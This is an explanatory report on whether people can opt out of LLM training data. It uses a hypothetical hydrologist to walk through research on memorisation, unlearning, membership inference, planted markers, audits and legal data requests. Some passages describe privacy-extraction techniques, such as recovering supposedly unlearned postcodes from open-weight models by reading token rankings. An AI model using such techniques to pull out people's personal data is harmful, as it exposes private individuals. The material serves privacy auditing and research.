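A matcher is most likely to miss passages that don't name the person, but a model may also have trouble connecting these passages with a name. Wei and colleagues tested this with chat logs in which someone talked about their life under a username. When the model was given the username and had to choose the right description of the person from ten, its accuracy was close to chance. It did better when given the description, picking the right username up to 34% of the time for chats that had appeared 64 times,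 compared with 10% for guessing.

The order of training also mattered. Models that saw the biographies only in the first quarter of training had forgotten them by the end. Models that saw them only in the last quarter remembered more than those that saw them throughout. For a doubtful match, such as a page with a 30% chance of being about Helen, a developer could therefore put the page early in training instead of deleting it. If the page was about someone else, that person would lose less.

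### When one removal affects someone else

Forgotten details can come back, however. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, trained existing models further on text containing email addresses, each appearing once. In 177 cases, a model didn't produce an address soon after training on it but did later, after training on other text. When the researchers removed later text that overlapped with the names in those addresses and repeated the training, the models produced only 10 of the addresses. A page about another Helen Marsh could perhaps bring back details about the hydrologist in a similar way.

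Borkar and colleagues also simulated opt-outs. They deleted from the data the addresses that a model produced in response to 25,000 prompts, then retrained the model from the same starting point. The new model produced other people's addresses that the first one hadn't. These had already been close to being memorised. Removing a random 10% of the addresses had a similar effect, and chance differences between training runs didn't explain the effect.

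Even so, a large number of opt-outs would probably reduce the total leakage, though it could still expose a few people who had been safe before. In a separate experiment, a model trained on all the addresses produced 283 of them, while a model trained on half of them produced 57. Adding addresses also usually made the existing ones easier to extract. The experiments used small models and additional training on a narrow dataset, so these effects may be weaker in a full training run.

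### What to unlearn

A developer that wants to change an existing model first has to know what the model has learned about Helen. Most unlearning methods need a *forget set*, a list of the material to remove.

*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) presents a way to compile such a list. Its WikiMem dataset contains sentence templates for 243 kinds of facts about people, such as occupation or place of birth. To test a fact, Staufer checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the true version of a sentence than to versions with wrong answers. He also adjusts for the probabilities it would assign for people in general and for people with similar names.

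He tested 15 models on five facts about each of 200 people with entries in Wikidata, half of them well known and half less so. Under a strict test that required consistent results across different wordings, Llama 3.1-8B had memorised 38.8% of the facts about the well-known people and 22.4% of those about the others. When one successful wording was enough, the rate for well-known people rose above 80%. A developer could therefore report very different amounts of personal data in the same model, depending on the test.

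That model had memorised at least one fact about 97 of the 100 lesser-known people, but these people were better documented than Helen, who has no Wikidata entry. The method also requires someone to supply the true answer, so the developer would have to know about Helen's depression already to check whether a model had learned about it.

### Whether unlearning lasts

The most reliable way to remove data's influence from a model is to retrain the model without that data. Retraining for every request would cost too much, but a developer can get the same result by excluding Helen's pages from the next model it already plans to train. Unlearning methods are meant to achieve this before the next model is trained.

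In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested how well five methods make a model forget private information. They invented 400 people, each with a birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, and trained a model to memorise these details. They then applied each method to some of these details.

Many removal methods train the model to consider the correct answer less likely. After training with one of these methods, the model typically answered questions about postcodes with nonsense. But researchers recovered up to 97% of the postcodes by choosing the least likely letter or digit at each step. This worked because the method had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the model's ranking.

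This requires access to the model's internal scores, which ordinary chatbot users don't have but anyone who downloads an open-weight model does. The 97% figure is the highest result, for one method and one type of information, but the researchers saw similar recovery with other methods.

They also tried quantization, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory. Earlier research had found that quantization could bring back general knowledge after unlearning, but here it restored little of the private information. An auditor who relied on that test alone could wrongly conclude that the postcodes had been removed.

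Information can also return unintentionally. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes how further training on harmless data that doesn't include the forgotten material can make a model produce it again. Developers often train models further to add skills or adapt them to a customer, so a model that passed a test after unlearning would need retesting after each update.

Unlearning can also remove too much. Wei and colleagues tried three methods to make their largest Hubble model forget half of the biographies that had appeared 256 times. All three also damaged the model's knowledge of the other half, which it was supposed to keep. Unlearning Helen's details could damage what a model knows about her colleagues, even if the developer had matched every page correctly.

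"Unlearning" can also refer to methods that leave the model's parameters unchanged. Hu and colleagues describe some that add instructions to the user's prompt and others that alter how the system chooses its next word. The original information is still in the model, so for Helen these methods only suppress it in the output.

Even after complete removal, a model might still produce the information. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) points out that models generalise beyond their training data. The Hubble models trained without the fictional biographies could sometimes infer a person's nationality from the name alone. Similarly, a model might guess where Helen lives from the name of her university.

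### The names ChatGPT wouldn't say

Around the start of December 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT would not output the name "David Mayer". 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that the chat ended immediately if a user's message contained the name. Several other names had the same effect, including those of the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain and the Australian mayor Brian Hood.

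The block was in the ChatGPT app, not in the underlying model. Willison (2024) noted that it didn't affect OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies use its models. Those companies' products could still give answers about the same people.

OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold some information to protect people's privacy. It later removed the block on the name David Mayer and, according to the AI Incident Database, admitted that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name". OpenAI didn't explain why the tool had flagged it.

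The block affected everyone called David Mayer, so if it was meant for one of them, all the others were false matches. Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn't ChatGPT say this dead professor's name?* describes one David Mayer, a theatre professor in Manchester who died in 2023. A Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used his name as an alias, and the professor spent his last years dealing with blocked payments and disrupted travel. OpenAI wouldn't say whether the block had anything to do with him.

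A block on "Helen Marsh" would do the same, and would mostly suppress information about people other than the hydrologist. It would also miss an answer that described her without naming her.

Blocking a person's name could also draw attention to that person. Once the blocked names became known, people looked for reasons. Hood had taken legal action after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had been arrested for bribery, and Turley had complained about invented accusations of sexual harassment. Turley objected to being "effectively erased" after pointing out the error. Zittrain said he hadn't asked for a block at all.

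When a match is wrong, suppression is easier to notice and reverse than deletion. Users could see that something had happened to David Mayer's name, and OpenAI could reverse it within days. If a developer had deleted all his pages before training, probably nobody would have noticed, and correcting the mistake would have meant training the model on them.

OpenAI now decides case by case, through the request procedure described earlier. It advises people to specify the type of information and include web addresses that appear in the chats. This could help it suppress one detail about the right person instead of a whole name, but OpenAI doesn't explain in its instructions how it distinguishes people who share a name. Taken literally, its promise to keep the details out of ChatGPT's responses also covers responses that use web search.

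### What opt-outs cost in model quality

Developers might resist opt-outs if removing data made their models noticeably worse. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, which examines opt-outs by websites. They took a large collection of educational web pages and removed every site that, as of January 2025, blocked any of a list of AI crawlers, which cut the number of tokens by 8%. They then trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, one using the full collection and the other using the reduced one.

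Averaged over ten general tests, the model trained on the reduced collection scored 42.8 and the model trained on the full collection scored 42.5, so the removal did no measurable harm. Removing another 1,158 news publishers, which supplied about 4% of the remaining tokens, gave a score of 42.6.

Medicine was an exception. The researchers trained a model without the blocked sites, then added the blocked medical sites back near the end of training. In the longest runs, the model scored 63.0 on questions about biomedical research, compared with 61.4 without those sites.

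These results suggest that person-level opt-outs would do little harm to a model's general ability. In the worked estimate, a million requests affected at most about 2% of the pages in one crawl, much less than the 8% of tokens that Fan and colleagues removed. General tests also rarely include questions about private individuals.

But website opt-outs may have little effect on a model partly because they leave so much information behind. Before the removal, 0.354% of documents shared a 50-token passage with a *New York Times* article. Afterwards, 0.267% still did, largely because other sites had republished the newspaper's text, so the model could still learn much of the same material. A person-level opt-out is supposed to remove the copies too, so a model might lose information that a website opt-out would leave in place.

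The effect would also depend on who opted out and how the developer removed their pages. If many hydrologists opted out and the developer deleted whole pages, a model could lose knowledge about floods, much as Fan's models did worse in medicine without the major medical sites. Opt-outs by famous people could cause larger losses because many pages mention them. Kandpal and colleagues had to delete about 30% of C4 to remove every document relevant to a few hundred trivia questions. Masking would preserve more of this material than deletion.

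Fan and colleagues say they don't know whether their results hold for larger models. A 1.5-billion-parameter model learns few rare facts, so it loses less knowledge than a larger model would when a developer removes the pages that contain them.

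## Testing a model from outside

Suppose a developer tells Helen Marsh that it removed her data before training its latest model. She can't inspect the training data, so her only evidence is how the model behaves. She could ask the model about herself or measure how well it predicts a text that mentions her. If she had hidden a marker on her website in advance, she could also test the model for traces of it.

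### Asking the model

*What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) presents LMP2, a browser tool that shows people what a language model associates with their name. The tool adapts the WikiMem templates to models that people can use only through a company's service. Users enter their full name, choose three of 50 features, such as eye colour or employer, and give the true answer for each.

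The tool then sends the model unfinished sentences, such as "Helen Marsh lives in Sh", and asks it to complete the last word. It tries each of five wordings with the first two letters of the true answer and with 20 random pairs of letters, for at least 105 prompts per feature. Finally, it shows the most common answers and a confidence score, which is high if the model keeps producing the same answer.

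The researchers used two controls to separate knowledge about a person from guesses. The tool repeats the prompts with "This person" instead of the name and adjusts for answers the model would give about anybody. The researchers also tested eight models on 100 famous people and 100 invented names. They made the names by recombining common first names and surnames, and discarded any that belonged to real people. The models could only guess about the invented people, because no web page could have described them. Confidence was generally much higher for the famous people, but models sometimes repeated a wrong answer with high confidence, such as "ambidextrous" for handedness.

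Of the 458 EU residents in the user studies, 303 tried the tool with GPT-4o and 155 only answered a survey. The model's top answer was correct 45% of the time. Accuracy reached at least 60% for 11 features: gender, sexual orientation, native language, languages spoken, eye colour, hair colour, facial hair, citizenship, place of education, awards received and number of people killed. Only eight people checked the number of people they had killed, which was presumably zero, and only three checked their awards.

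| Feature | People who chose it | Top answer correct | Users who said it was online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 105 | 94% | 87% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% | 66% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% | 33% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% | 83% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% | 49% |
| Medical condition | 9 | 0% | 33% |

A correct answer doesn't show that the model memorized a page about the person, since a name like "Helen Marsh" already suggests a woman who speaks English. Accuracy was 50% for people who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background and 28% for those who thought it didn't. Answers about people with rare names were correct slightly less often than answers about people with common ones, although a rare name should be easier to link to the right person. GPT-4o also did badly on occupations, even though most users said theirs was online.

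Some results suggest more than guessing. Answers were correct 61% of the time for details that users had seen or put online, compared with 32% for other details. But this comparison pools different features, including gender, which is easy to guess and usually online. GPT-4o also did well on less common traits, such as blue eyes, and the researchers think naive guessing can't easily explain this. The tool's hints may have helped. A sentence ending in "bl" strongly suggests "blue", and the random letter pairs never included "bl" because each contained a vowel. The "This person" control should correct for some of this help, but perhaps not all.

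An exact date of birth is better evidence, since a random guess has less than a 1 in 35,000 chance of being right. If a model without web search repeatedly gave Helen's birth date without any hints, it probably learned the date from its training data. She still wouldn't know whether the developer had ignored her request or missed a single page. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) concludes that such tests establish associations but not their source. An answer could also be about the estate agent. Helen could specify "the hydrologist", but that would give the model another clue to guess from.

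If the model doesn't answer, the developer may have removed Helen's data or may be using output suppression. Helen could ask the same question through the developer's API, which usually has fewer filters than the chatbot. If only the API answered, that would suggest the chatbot was suppressing the information. If neither answered, the forum post could still be in the training data, because a model is unlikely to learn a fact from one page well enough to repeat it.

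### How membership inference works

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, developed an early version for models that sort records into categories. They trained a second model to recognise how the original model's predictions differed between records it had trained on and records it hadn't. One of their tests used hospital discharge records, where a person's presence in the dataset can reveal something private.

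For a language model, the test usually has three steps:

1. **Score the text.** The tester runs the text through the model, records the probability that the model gives each token, and averages the logarithms of these probabilities. Training on a text tends to raise its score.
2. **Compare the score with a reference.** Some texts are predictable even to a model that has never trained on them, such as a standard copyright notice. The tester therefore subtracts the score from a reference model, ideally one trained on the same data without that text.
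3. **Set a threshold.** The tester scores texts that are known to be absent from the training data and chooses a threshold that only a small share of them exceed, such as 1%. Any text above it counts as a likely member of the training data.

Helen would struggle with the first step because she needs both the exact text and the model's probabilities for it. She can't test a forum post she has never seen. Anyone can calculate the probabilities for a model with public weights, but Staufer and Morehouse found that commercial chat services reveal them only for text the model writes itself, if at all.

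Even with full access, false positives would be a problem. Suppose the developer removed all 50 of Helen's pages and she tests each one with a false-positive rate of 1%. If the errors are independent, there is a 39% chance that the test wrongly flags at least one page.

### Tests that barely beat chance

Some early tests seemed to work well because researchers had compared texts from different periods. The WikiMIA benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training texts and articles from after 2023 as texts the models hadn't seen. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *CheckMIABench* that another team detected 94.7% of the older articles, with a false-positive rate of 5%, by checking only which words each article contained, without using a language model's scores.

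Wang and colleagues made a fairer comparison with Pythia, a family of models whose developers published the training data and its order. They took each model at one point in training and compared texts it had already been trained on with texts that came later in the order. Since the order was random, the two groups differed only by chance. They tried six published tests on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and none did significantly better than guessing.

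Researchers often summarise such results with the AUC, the probability that a test scores a random training text higher than a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tried 18 tests on the OLMo 2 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters. The best tests had an average AUC of 0.68, and curated maths problems were much easier to detect than other texts. Deliberately using unseen texts that differed from the training texts shifted the AUC by as much as 0.42.

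Most of these tests need little compute, and one that uses more might do better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), training more than 4,000 reference models. In most experiments, they compared the target with 128 reference models, each trained on a different random part of the data. The test clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 for models that had seen each text once, and was only 0.55 for the largest model, which had a billion parameters. Repetition raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74 when a small model saw half as many texts twice each.

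### A test with a nearly perfect reference

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how well the test works with a better reference model than any outsider could get. They repeated a late stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, a billion-parameter model, and swapped 7,814 documents into its 50 billion tokens of data. They chose each document at random from a pair matched by type, length and difficulty. The reference was the original model, which had trained on the same data in the same order except for the swaps.

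Training once on a new document raised the probability of its tokens by only about 2% on average, relative to its partner. The included document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, but the gains varied so much between documents that the test detected only 3.8% of the included ones at a false-positive rate of 1%. If one in 500 candidate documents had been in the training data, more than 99% of those flagged would be false positives.

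If the same rates applied to Helen's 50 pages and the developer had kept them all, the test would flag about two. If the developer had removed them all, the test would still have a 39% chance of flagging at least one. The results overlap too much for her to tell which had happened.

Other conditions gave better results:

| What the test looked for | Share detected at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
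| Any document seen once | 3.8% |
| The same, adjusted for random variation in each document's score | 8.8% |
| Short posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, with their own threshold | 52% |
| Scientific papers seen once, with their own threshold | About 6% |
| Scientific papers seen four times | 41% |
| Scientific papers seen eight times | 79% |

The rates for repeated papers are imprecise because the researchers had only about 100 pairs for each number of copies. Judging by the table, the forum post might still be easier to detect than Helen's long scientific papers, if she had its text. But she would need a good reference. With a separate threshold for each type of text, the average detection rate was 16.5% with the nearly perfect reference, 8.2% with a model trained on the same data in a different order, and 2.8% with an earlier public version of the same model.

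Testing a group of documents together works much better than testing them one at a time. With the best reference, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting the training at the 5% significance level, compared with 87 pairs when the reference was the earlier public version. After the developers' standard further training turned the model into a chatbot, 89% of the average effect remained.

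Helen could therefore learn more by testing all her known pages as a group, but she would need a similar set of pages that the developer definitely hadn't used. A poorly matched set can produce a convincing false result. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unseen scientific papers with unseen Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly concluded in more than 99.9% of trials that the model had trained on the papers. The model had trained on other papers, which raised the unseen papers' scores by more than a paper's own inclusion raised its score relative to its partner. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of university staff pages might predict Helen's pages well without having seen them.

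### Why a positive result may not be proof

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that this kind of test can't give a judge convincing evidence against a commercial developer. To show that a false positive is unlikely, an accuser must know how the model would have scored the text if it hadn't been trained on it. That requires training a second model without the text, and an outsider doesn't have the data or the money to do so.

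The obvious comparison texts have flaws. Texts published after the model's training differ in topic and style from earlier ones. Texts from just before and just after the cutoff date are more alike, but comparing them doesn't test for the use of older pages, and the developer may have stopped crawling a site months before the official cutoff. An author could compare a published text with unpublished drafts, but publication also changes what other people write.

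Zhang and colleagues illustrate the last problem with Harry Potter. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model that had never trained on the books would still predict the "Harry Potter" version better, because reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles use that name.

If the model predicts Helen's staff page well because it trained on the flood story, a copyright owner would consider the result a false positive. For a person-level opt-out, it might reveal a real failure, because the developer still missed one of her mentions. But the test can't distinguish this from a model that learned similar phrases from pages about other hydrologists. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that tests frequently mistake texts similar to the training data for the training data itself,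 and showed how an accused developer could use this to discredit an auditor.

Copies can also cause a test to miss training on a person's information. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a paraphrased or slightly altered text may preserve sensitive information without matching the original. Helen could get a negative result for the original forum post while the developer was training on a paraphrase.

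The experiment by Banaei and colleagues doesn't overcome the objection, because they had the second model that an outsider lacks. But it suggests that a developer, or someone with access to the developer's data and enough computing power, could produce much better evidence than Helen could.

Zhang and colleagues consider word-for-word reproduction more convincing. If a short prompt makes a model write two or three unusual sentences exactly as they appear on a web page, coincidence is a poor explanation. Helen would still have to rule out that the model found the sentences through web search, and it could have learned them from a copy of the page. A failed attempt is weak evidence that the page wasn't used, because models can reproduce only a small part of what they trained on.

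### Planting a marker before the crawl

Zhang and colleagues also recommend a method that needs no second model. Suppose Helen generates 1,000 random strings of letters and numbers, picks one at random, hides it in the code of her personal web page and keeps the other 999 secret. When the developer releases a new model, she uses it to score all 1,000 strings. If the published string is among the ten highest, she concludes that the developer trained on her page.

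If the model never trained on the published string, that string is no more likely than any of the others to be in the top ten, so the chance of a false positive is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. In general, if Helen generates *N* strings and accepts any of the top *k* ranks, the false-positive rate is at most *k*/*N*. This holds for any model and any training method, because the unused strings provide the valid comparison that ordinary membership inference lacks. She must choose the string at random, and publishing it must not affect other pages. Hiding it in the code helps, since few people would read or quote it there.

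The guarantee limits only false positives, so the test may still miss a page the developer used. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) describes researchers planting invented passages in the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Repeating short and medium-length passages 100 times didn't help detection, though the study found evidence that traps can work in a real model. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024) found that markers become harder to detect as the dataset grows, but detection remains strong if the model grows too. A developer's cleaning software might also delete a hidden string and keep the rest of the page.

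A *watermark* spreads the marker through ordinary text. In one version, a secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the writer uses green words more often than usual. A model trained on enough of this text will also use green words more often. Zhang and colleagues cite research that detected a watermark when it covered as little as 5% of the training text, but one person's pages would make up a far smaller share of a commercial dataset.

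*Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) uses a secret selection of word pairs as the watermark. The test checks whether the model's use of those pairs has shifted more than its use of other pairs. It needs only the model's text, so it could work on a chatbot that doesn't output its probabilities. The test's limit on false positives holds for any model or training method. Watermarks probably suit a publisher with a large archive better than someone with a small website.

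All these methods require control of a page before a crawler copies it. The university could mark Helen's staff page and the newspaper could mark its flood story, but she can't mark either herself. Her friend might be able to mark the forum post, if the forum allowed it. None of them can change copies already in old snapshots.

Helen could still use a marker to test the opt-out. After the developer accepted her request, she could publish a new page with her full name, her job and a random string. If a later model had trained on it, the developer would have failed to exclude a page that was easy to match. One page would probably leave too weak a trace to detect, but a privacy group could ask thousands of requesters to do the same and analyse the results together. Even then, the test wouldn't show whether the developer could recognise her on a page that only called her "Helen from the river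 lab".

| Test | What a positive result shows about the opt-out | What a negative result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Asking about the person | The model connects the information with the name, but it may have guessed, searched the web or learned about a namesake | The model didn't give the information this time, but it may still be in the training data |
| Membership inference on one text | The developer may have trained on this text or a similar one | Very little, because the test misses most texts that a model saw only once |
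| Membership inference on a group of texts | The developer probably trained on some of them, if the comparison texts are a close match | The developer may have removed most of them, if the test was sensitive enough, but mentions outside the group remain unchecked |
| Word-for-word reproduction without web search | The developer almost certainly trained on the text or a copy, either by ignoring the request or by missing a match | Very little, because models reproduce few of their training texts |
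| Random marker or watermark | The developer trained on the marked material, with a known limit on the chance of a false positive | The developer may have excluded the material, or the marker may have been too weak, and unmarked pages remain unchecked |

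## Audits, and whether unverified opt-outs mean anything

Helen Marsh can only infer from a model's behaviour what its developer trained it on, but the developer can check the training data directly. With the developer's cooperation, an auditor could search that data, trace opt-out requests through the company's records, and read samples of both the pages it removed and the pages it kept.

### Searching the data

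The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its Olmo models, and its OLMoTrace tool finds passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in that data. If every developer offered a search tool, Helen could look for her name before and after her opt-out request, but so could anyone else, including someone who wanted her old address. A developer could restrict the tool to verified requesters, although those named Helen Marsh would still see each other's pages when they searched for their name.

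An empty search result confirms removal only if the tool searches the same files that developers train on. This was at issue when Reisner (2025), in the Atlantic article *The Company Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers*, accused the nonprofit web archive Common Crawl of misleading publishers. Common Crawl had agreed to remove articles from the *New York Times* and had confirmed a similar request from the Danish Rights Alliance. The Atlantic reported that content from both was still available, according to *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026).

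In *Setting the Record Straight*, Common Crawl's director, Skrenta (2025), denied lying to anyone. He said Common Crawl can't edit its archive files after publication "without breaking their integrity". Instead, it leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and makes them inaccessible through its public search tools. He wrote that a search result of "no captures" reflects how Common Crawl generates its indices, not what it stores.

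The two sides therefore agree that old files can still contain a page after a removal request, but disagree about whether Common Crawl misled the publishers. A publisher who searched the index and found nothing could easily have concluded that the articles were gone. Helen could make the same mistake if a developer used an index search to confirm her removal. Outsiders could check Common Crawl's files because they are public, but they can't check a company's private dataset.

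Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) describes an April letter on behalf of 20 publishers, including CNN and NBC, that urged Common Crawl to honour removal requests. In June, the trade body Digital Content Next alleged that Common Crawl had sometimes confirmed that it was complying, then said much later that the cost of solving technical problems had prevented it from doing so. Tobitt reports that the trade body's lawyers were considering whether such statements amounted to misrepresentation.

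### Records of requests

A developer could keep a log of every request, with its date, the details searched for, the pages removed and the training runs that followed. An auditor could then check whether a request that arrived in March affected a model that began training in June. But the log can't include requests that never arrived, as happened in the English health service.

From late 2013, patients could ask their family doctor to register a "type 2" objection, which was supposed to stop identifiable health data being shared for purposes beyond their own care. Digital Health's *Delay to 700,000 patient opt-outs* (2015) reported that the national body responsible had not acted on about 700,000 objections, more than a year after patients had made them. The body said it lacked the "resources or processes" to handle so many, and it feared that applying them could interfere with care, for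 example by stopping invitations to health screenings. Pulse, a magazine for doctors, later reported that the true number was almost double the first estimate.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's privacy regulator, intervened in April 2016. Its *Health and Social Care Information Centre (HSCIC)* (2016) found that the HSCIC had offered patients an opt-out but not implemented it. The HSCIC, soon renamed NHS Digital, signed an undertaking to comply with the law. Once it had a system for applying the opt-outs, it removed 61.7 million of the more than 2.6 billion records it processed, or about 2.4%, according to Digital Health's *Data breaches ongoing as NHS Digital pushes opt-outs*.

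Auditors from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) checked the new system in December 2016 and found little work left to do, according to the ICO's *Statement on NHS Digital (formerly HSCIC) follow-up report* (2017). PublicTechnology reported in *NHS Digital avoids regulatory action from ICO over data opt-out errors* that the ICO would take no further action.

A second failure had already begun by then. In 2018, NHS Digital announced that it had never received about 150,000 patients' objections because of a coding error in software their doctors used. The error affected objections registered since the end of March 2015. NHS Digital could not apply these objections, and its own records would have contained no trace of them.

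NHS patients have unique identity numbers, so confusion between namesakes did not cause either failure. A developer with an excellent matcher could still lose requests between the web form and the team that runs the matcher. To find such losses, an auditor has to start from the people who made requests and trace each request to the dataset.

### How many pages a reviewer must read

To estimate precision, a reviewer reads a random sample of the pages the developer removed and counts how many were about the requester. A sample of 400 pages gives an estimate accurate to within about five percentage points. For Helen's request alone, the worked estimate was about 135 removed pages, so a reviewer could read them all.

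Recall is much harder to estimate because the missed pages are mixed in with the ones the developer kept. In the worked estimate, the developer keeps 9,865 pages with Helen's name, of which 15 are about her. A reviewer who reads 100 of the kept pages at random has an 86% chance of finding none about her, even though the matcher missed 30% of her pages.

If a share *s* of the kept pages are missed matches, the chance that a random sample of *n* pages contains none is about e^(−*sn*), which falls to 5% when *sn* is 3. A reviewer who finds no missed matches in *n* pages can therefore be 95% confident that *s* is below 3/*n*. With 100 pages, that limit is 3%, or 296 of Helen's kept pages. A clean sample of 100 is weak evidence that the matcher works, because if it had found 35 of her pages and missed 296, its recall would be only 11%.

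The same rule gives the sample needed to establish a chosen recall. Let *N* be the number of pages kept, *A* the number of correct removals and *R* the recall to establish. The matcher can have missed at most *A*(1 − *R*)/*R* pages, so:

*n* = 3*NR* / (*A*(1 − *R*))

The table applies this to a large pool of requesters with names as common as Helen's. For each person, the developer keeps 9,865 pages on average and has correctly removed 35.

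| Recall to establish | Most pages missed per person | Kept pages to read, with no missed match among them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35 | About 850 |
| 70% | 15 | About 2,000 |
| 90% | 3.9 | About 7,600 |
| 95% | 1.8 | About 16,100 |
| 99% | 0.35 | About 83,700 |

Working at the census reviewers' speed, one person could review 7,600 pages in less than a week and 83,700 in about two months. A large company could do either. But a good matcher can easily fail the test. If its true recall were 95%, there would be only a 24% chance that a 7,600-page sample contained no missed matches. If the reviewer found two, the sample would have to grow to about 16,000 pages, with no more misses, to establish 90% recall.

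These samples give an average across many people. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of four missed matches for Helen alone, a reviewer would have to read 53% of her pages that were kept, or about 5,200. If only one missed match were left, the reviewer would have to read 95% of them. Her colleague Ottilie Penhaligon has such a rare name that the developer keeps only about 25 pages containing it, so a reviewer could check them all in minutes.

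An auditor can save some work by reading more of the pages that the matcher almost removed, since missed matches are more common there. The auditor still has to sample the rest, because the matcher may have given some of Helen's pages very low scores. The auditor should also group copies before sampling, because the matcher will probably treat them alike.

None of this covers the forum post, which isn't among the 9,865 pages. To look for posts like it by random sampling, reviewers would have to draw from the whole crawl.

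### Planting invented people

An auditor could create test pages instead of searching for rare real ones. The auditor would write pages about invented people, add them to the developer's data before matching starts, and submit opt-out requests in those people's names. Because the auditor knows where every mention is, they can easily count the ones the developer missed. If the developer removes all of 300 planted pages, each about a different person, the auditor can be 95% confident that recall on such pages is at least 99%. The kept-page method needed 83,700 pages to establish the same figure.

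The result applies only to the types of page the auditor plants. An auditor who plants 300 staff pages with full names and employers would learn nothing about how the developer handles posts that mention "Helen from the river lab". The auditor would need a separate set for each type, including maiden names, misspellings, old addresses and reworded copies of other planted pages. The developer's staff must not be able to recognise the planted pages, or they could handle them with unusual care.

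An auditor can test for wrong removals by planting pages about invented people who share the name of someone who opted out. Reaching 90% precision for Helen Marsh's name required a false-positive rate of at most 0.04%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is this low, the auditor would have to plant about 7,500 pages about other people called Helen Marsh and find that none were removed.

In a simpler check, a requester such as Helen could send half of the page addresses she knows to the developer and the other half only to the auditor, who would then count how many of the undisclosed pages the developer found. This would probably overstate recall, because pages that Helen can find are likely to be easier for a matcher to find too.

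### Proving which data went into a model

All these checks depend on the developer showing the auditor the data it really trains on. A dishonest developer could present a clean dataset and train on another, though cryptography can make this harder.

Before training, the developer hashes every document, then hashes the results together in pairs until one hash is left, and gives that hash to the auditor. Adding, changing or removing a single document would change the final hash, so the auditor can later check whether a dataset is the one the developer committed to.

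The developer also has to prove that it used this dataset to produce the model. It could save the model's parameters at, say, 1,000 points during training and commit to those as well. The auditor then randomly picks some stretches between saved points, repeats the training in them, and checks that the result is almost the same. If the developer had used other data in 100 of the 1,000 stretches, repeating ten would have a 65% chance of catching it. If it had done so in only one, the chance would be 1%. Repeating ten stretches would also cost 1% as much as the original training run, which is a lot of money for a leading model.

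A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer prove that the committed data produced the model without revealing either to the auditor. Generating such a proof takes far more computation than training the model.

Even a perfect proof would only show whether the dataset contained specific files, not whether it contained information about a specific person. The developer could use the hashes to prove that the exact text of the forum post was absent, but this wouldn't rule out a copy with one extra comma, which would have a different hash. Someone would still have to search the committed dataset for Helen and decide which pages were about her, and the proof would only guarantee that they had searched the right dataset.

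### Asking companies what they hold

Privacy law lets people ask a company for the data it holds about them. If this worked for training data, it would be the closest thing to an audit that Helen could start herself.

According to the UCLA Institute for Technology, Law & Policy (2024), researchers in California asked Inflection AI, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon for all the data about themselves that the companies had used to develop or train generative AI. Jaiyesimi and Wang, in *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*, describe the replies as thin and say that none addressed the question about training data. The companies also handled identity checks badly.

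A company might argue that scraped pages are public information, which California's privacy law exempts. But the researchers point out that the law requires a business either to provide the data or to explain why it doesn't have to. They asked the state's privacy agency to confirm that the right covers AI training data. The experiment was small and dates from 2024, so some companies may answer differently now, but it shows how hard it can be to get a record of the data a company holds before a removal, which someone needs to check that the removal happened.

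California also requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that the law lists 12 items to cover but doesn't specify how detailed a "high-level summary" must be. Developers regard their choice of data as a competitive advantage and worry that too much detail would reveal trade secrets.

OpenAI's short *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists broad sources, such as publicly available data, data from partners, material from users and synthetic data, but names no datasets. It gives the size as "trillions of tokens". OpenAI started collecting data in about 2018 and first used its datasets for development in 2021. OpenAI acknowledges that the data may include personal information.

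All of this would be true whether or not OpenAI had removed Helen's pages. Even a summary that named Common Crawl wouldn't show which snapshots the developer had used or what it had filtered out. A summary could help Helen only by ruling out a whole source. For example, if a developer stated that it used no web pages, she would have little reason to send it a request.

### Testing California's data brokers

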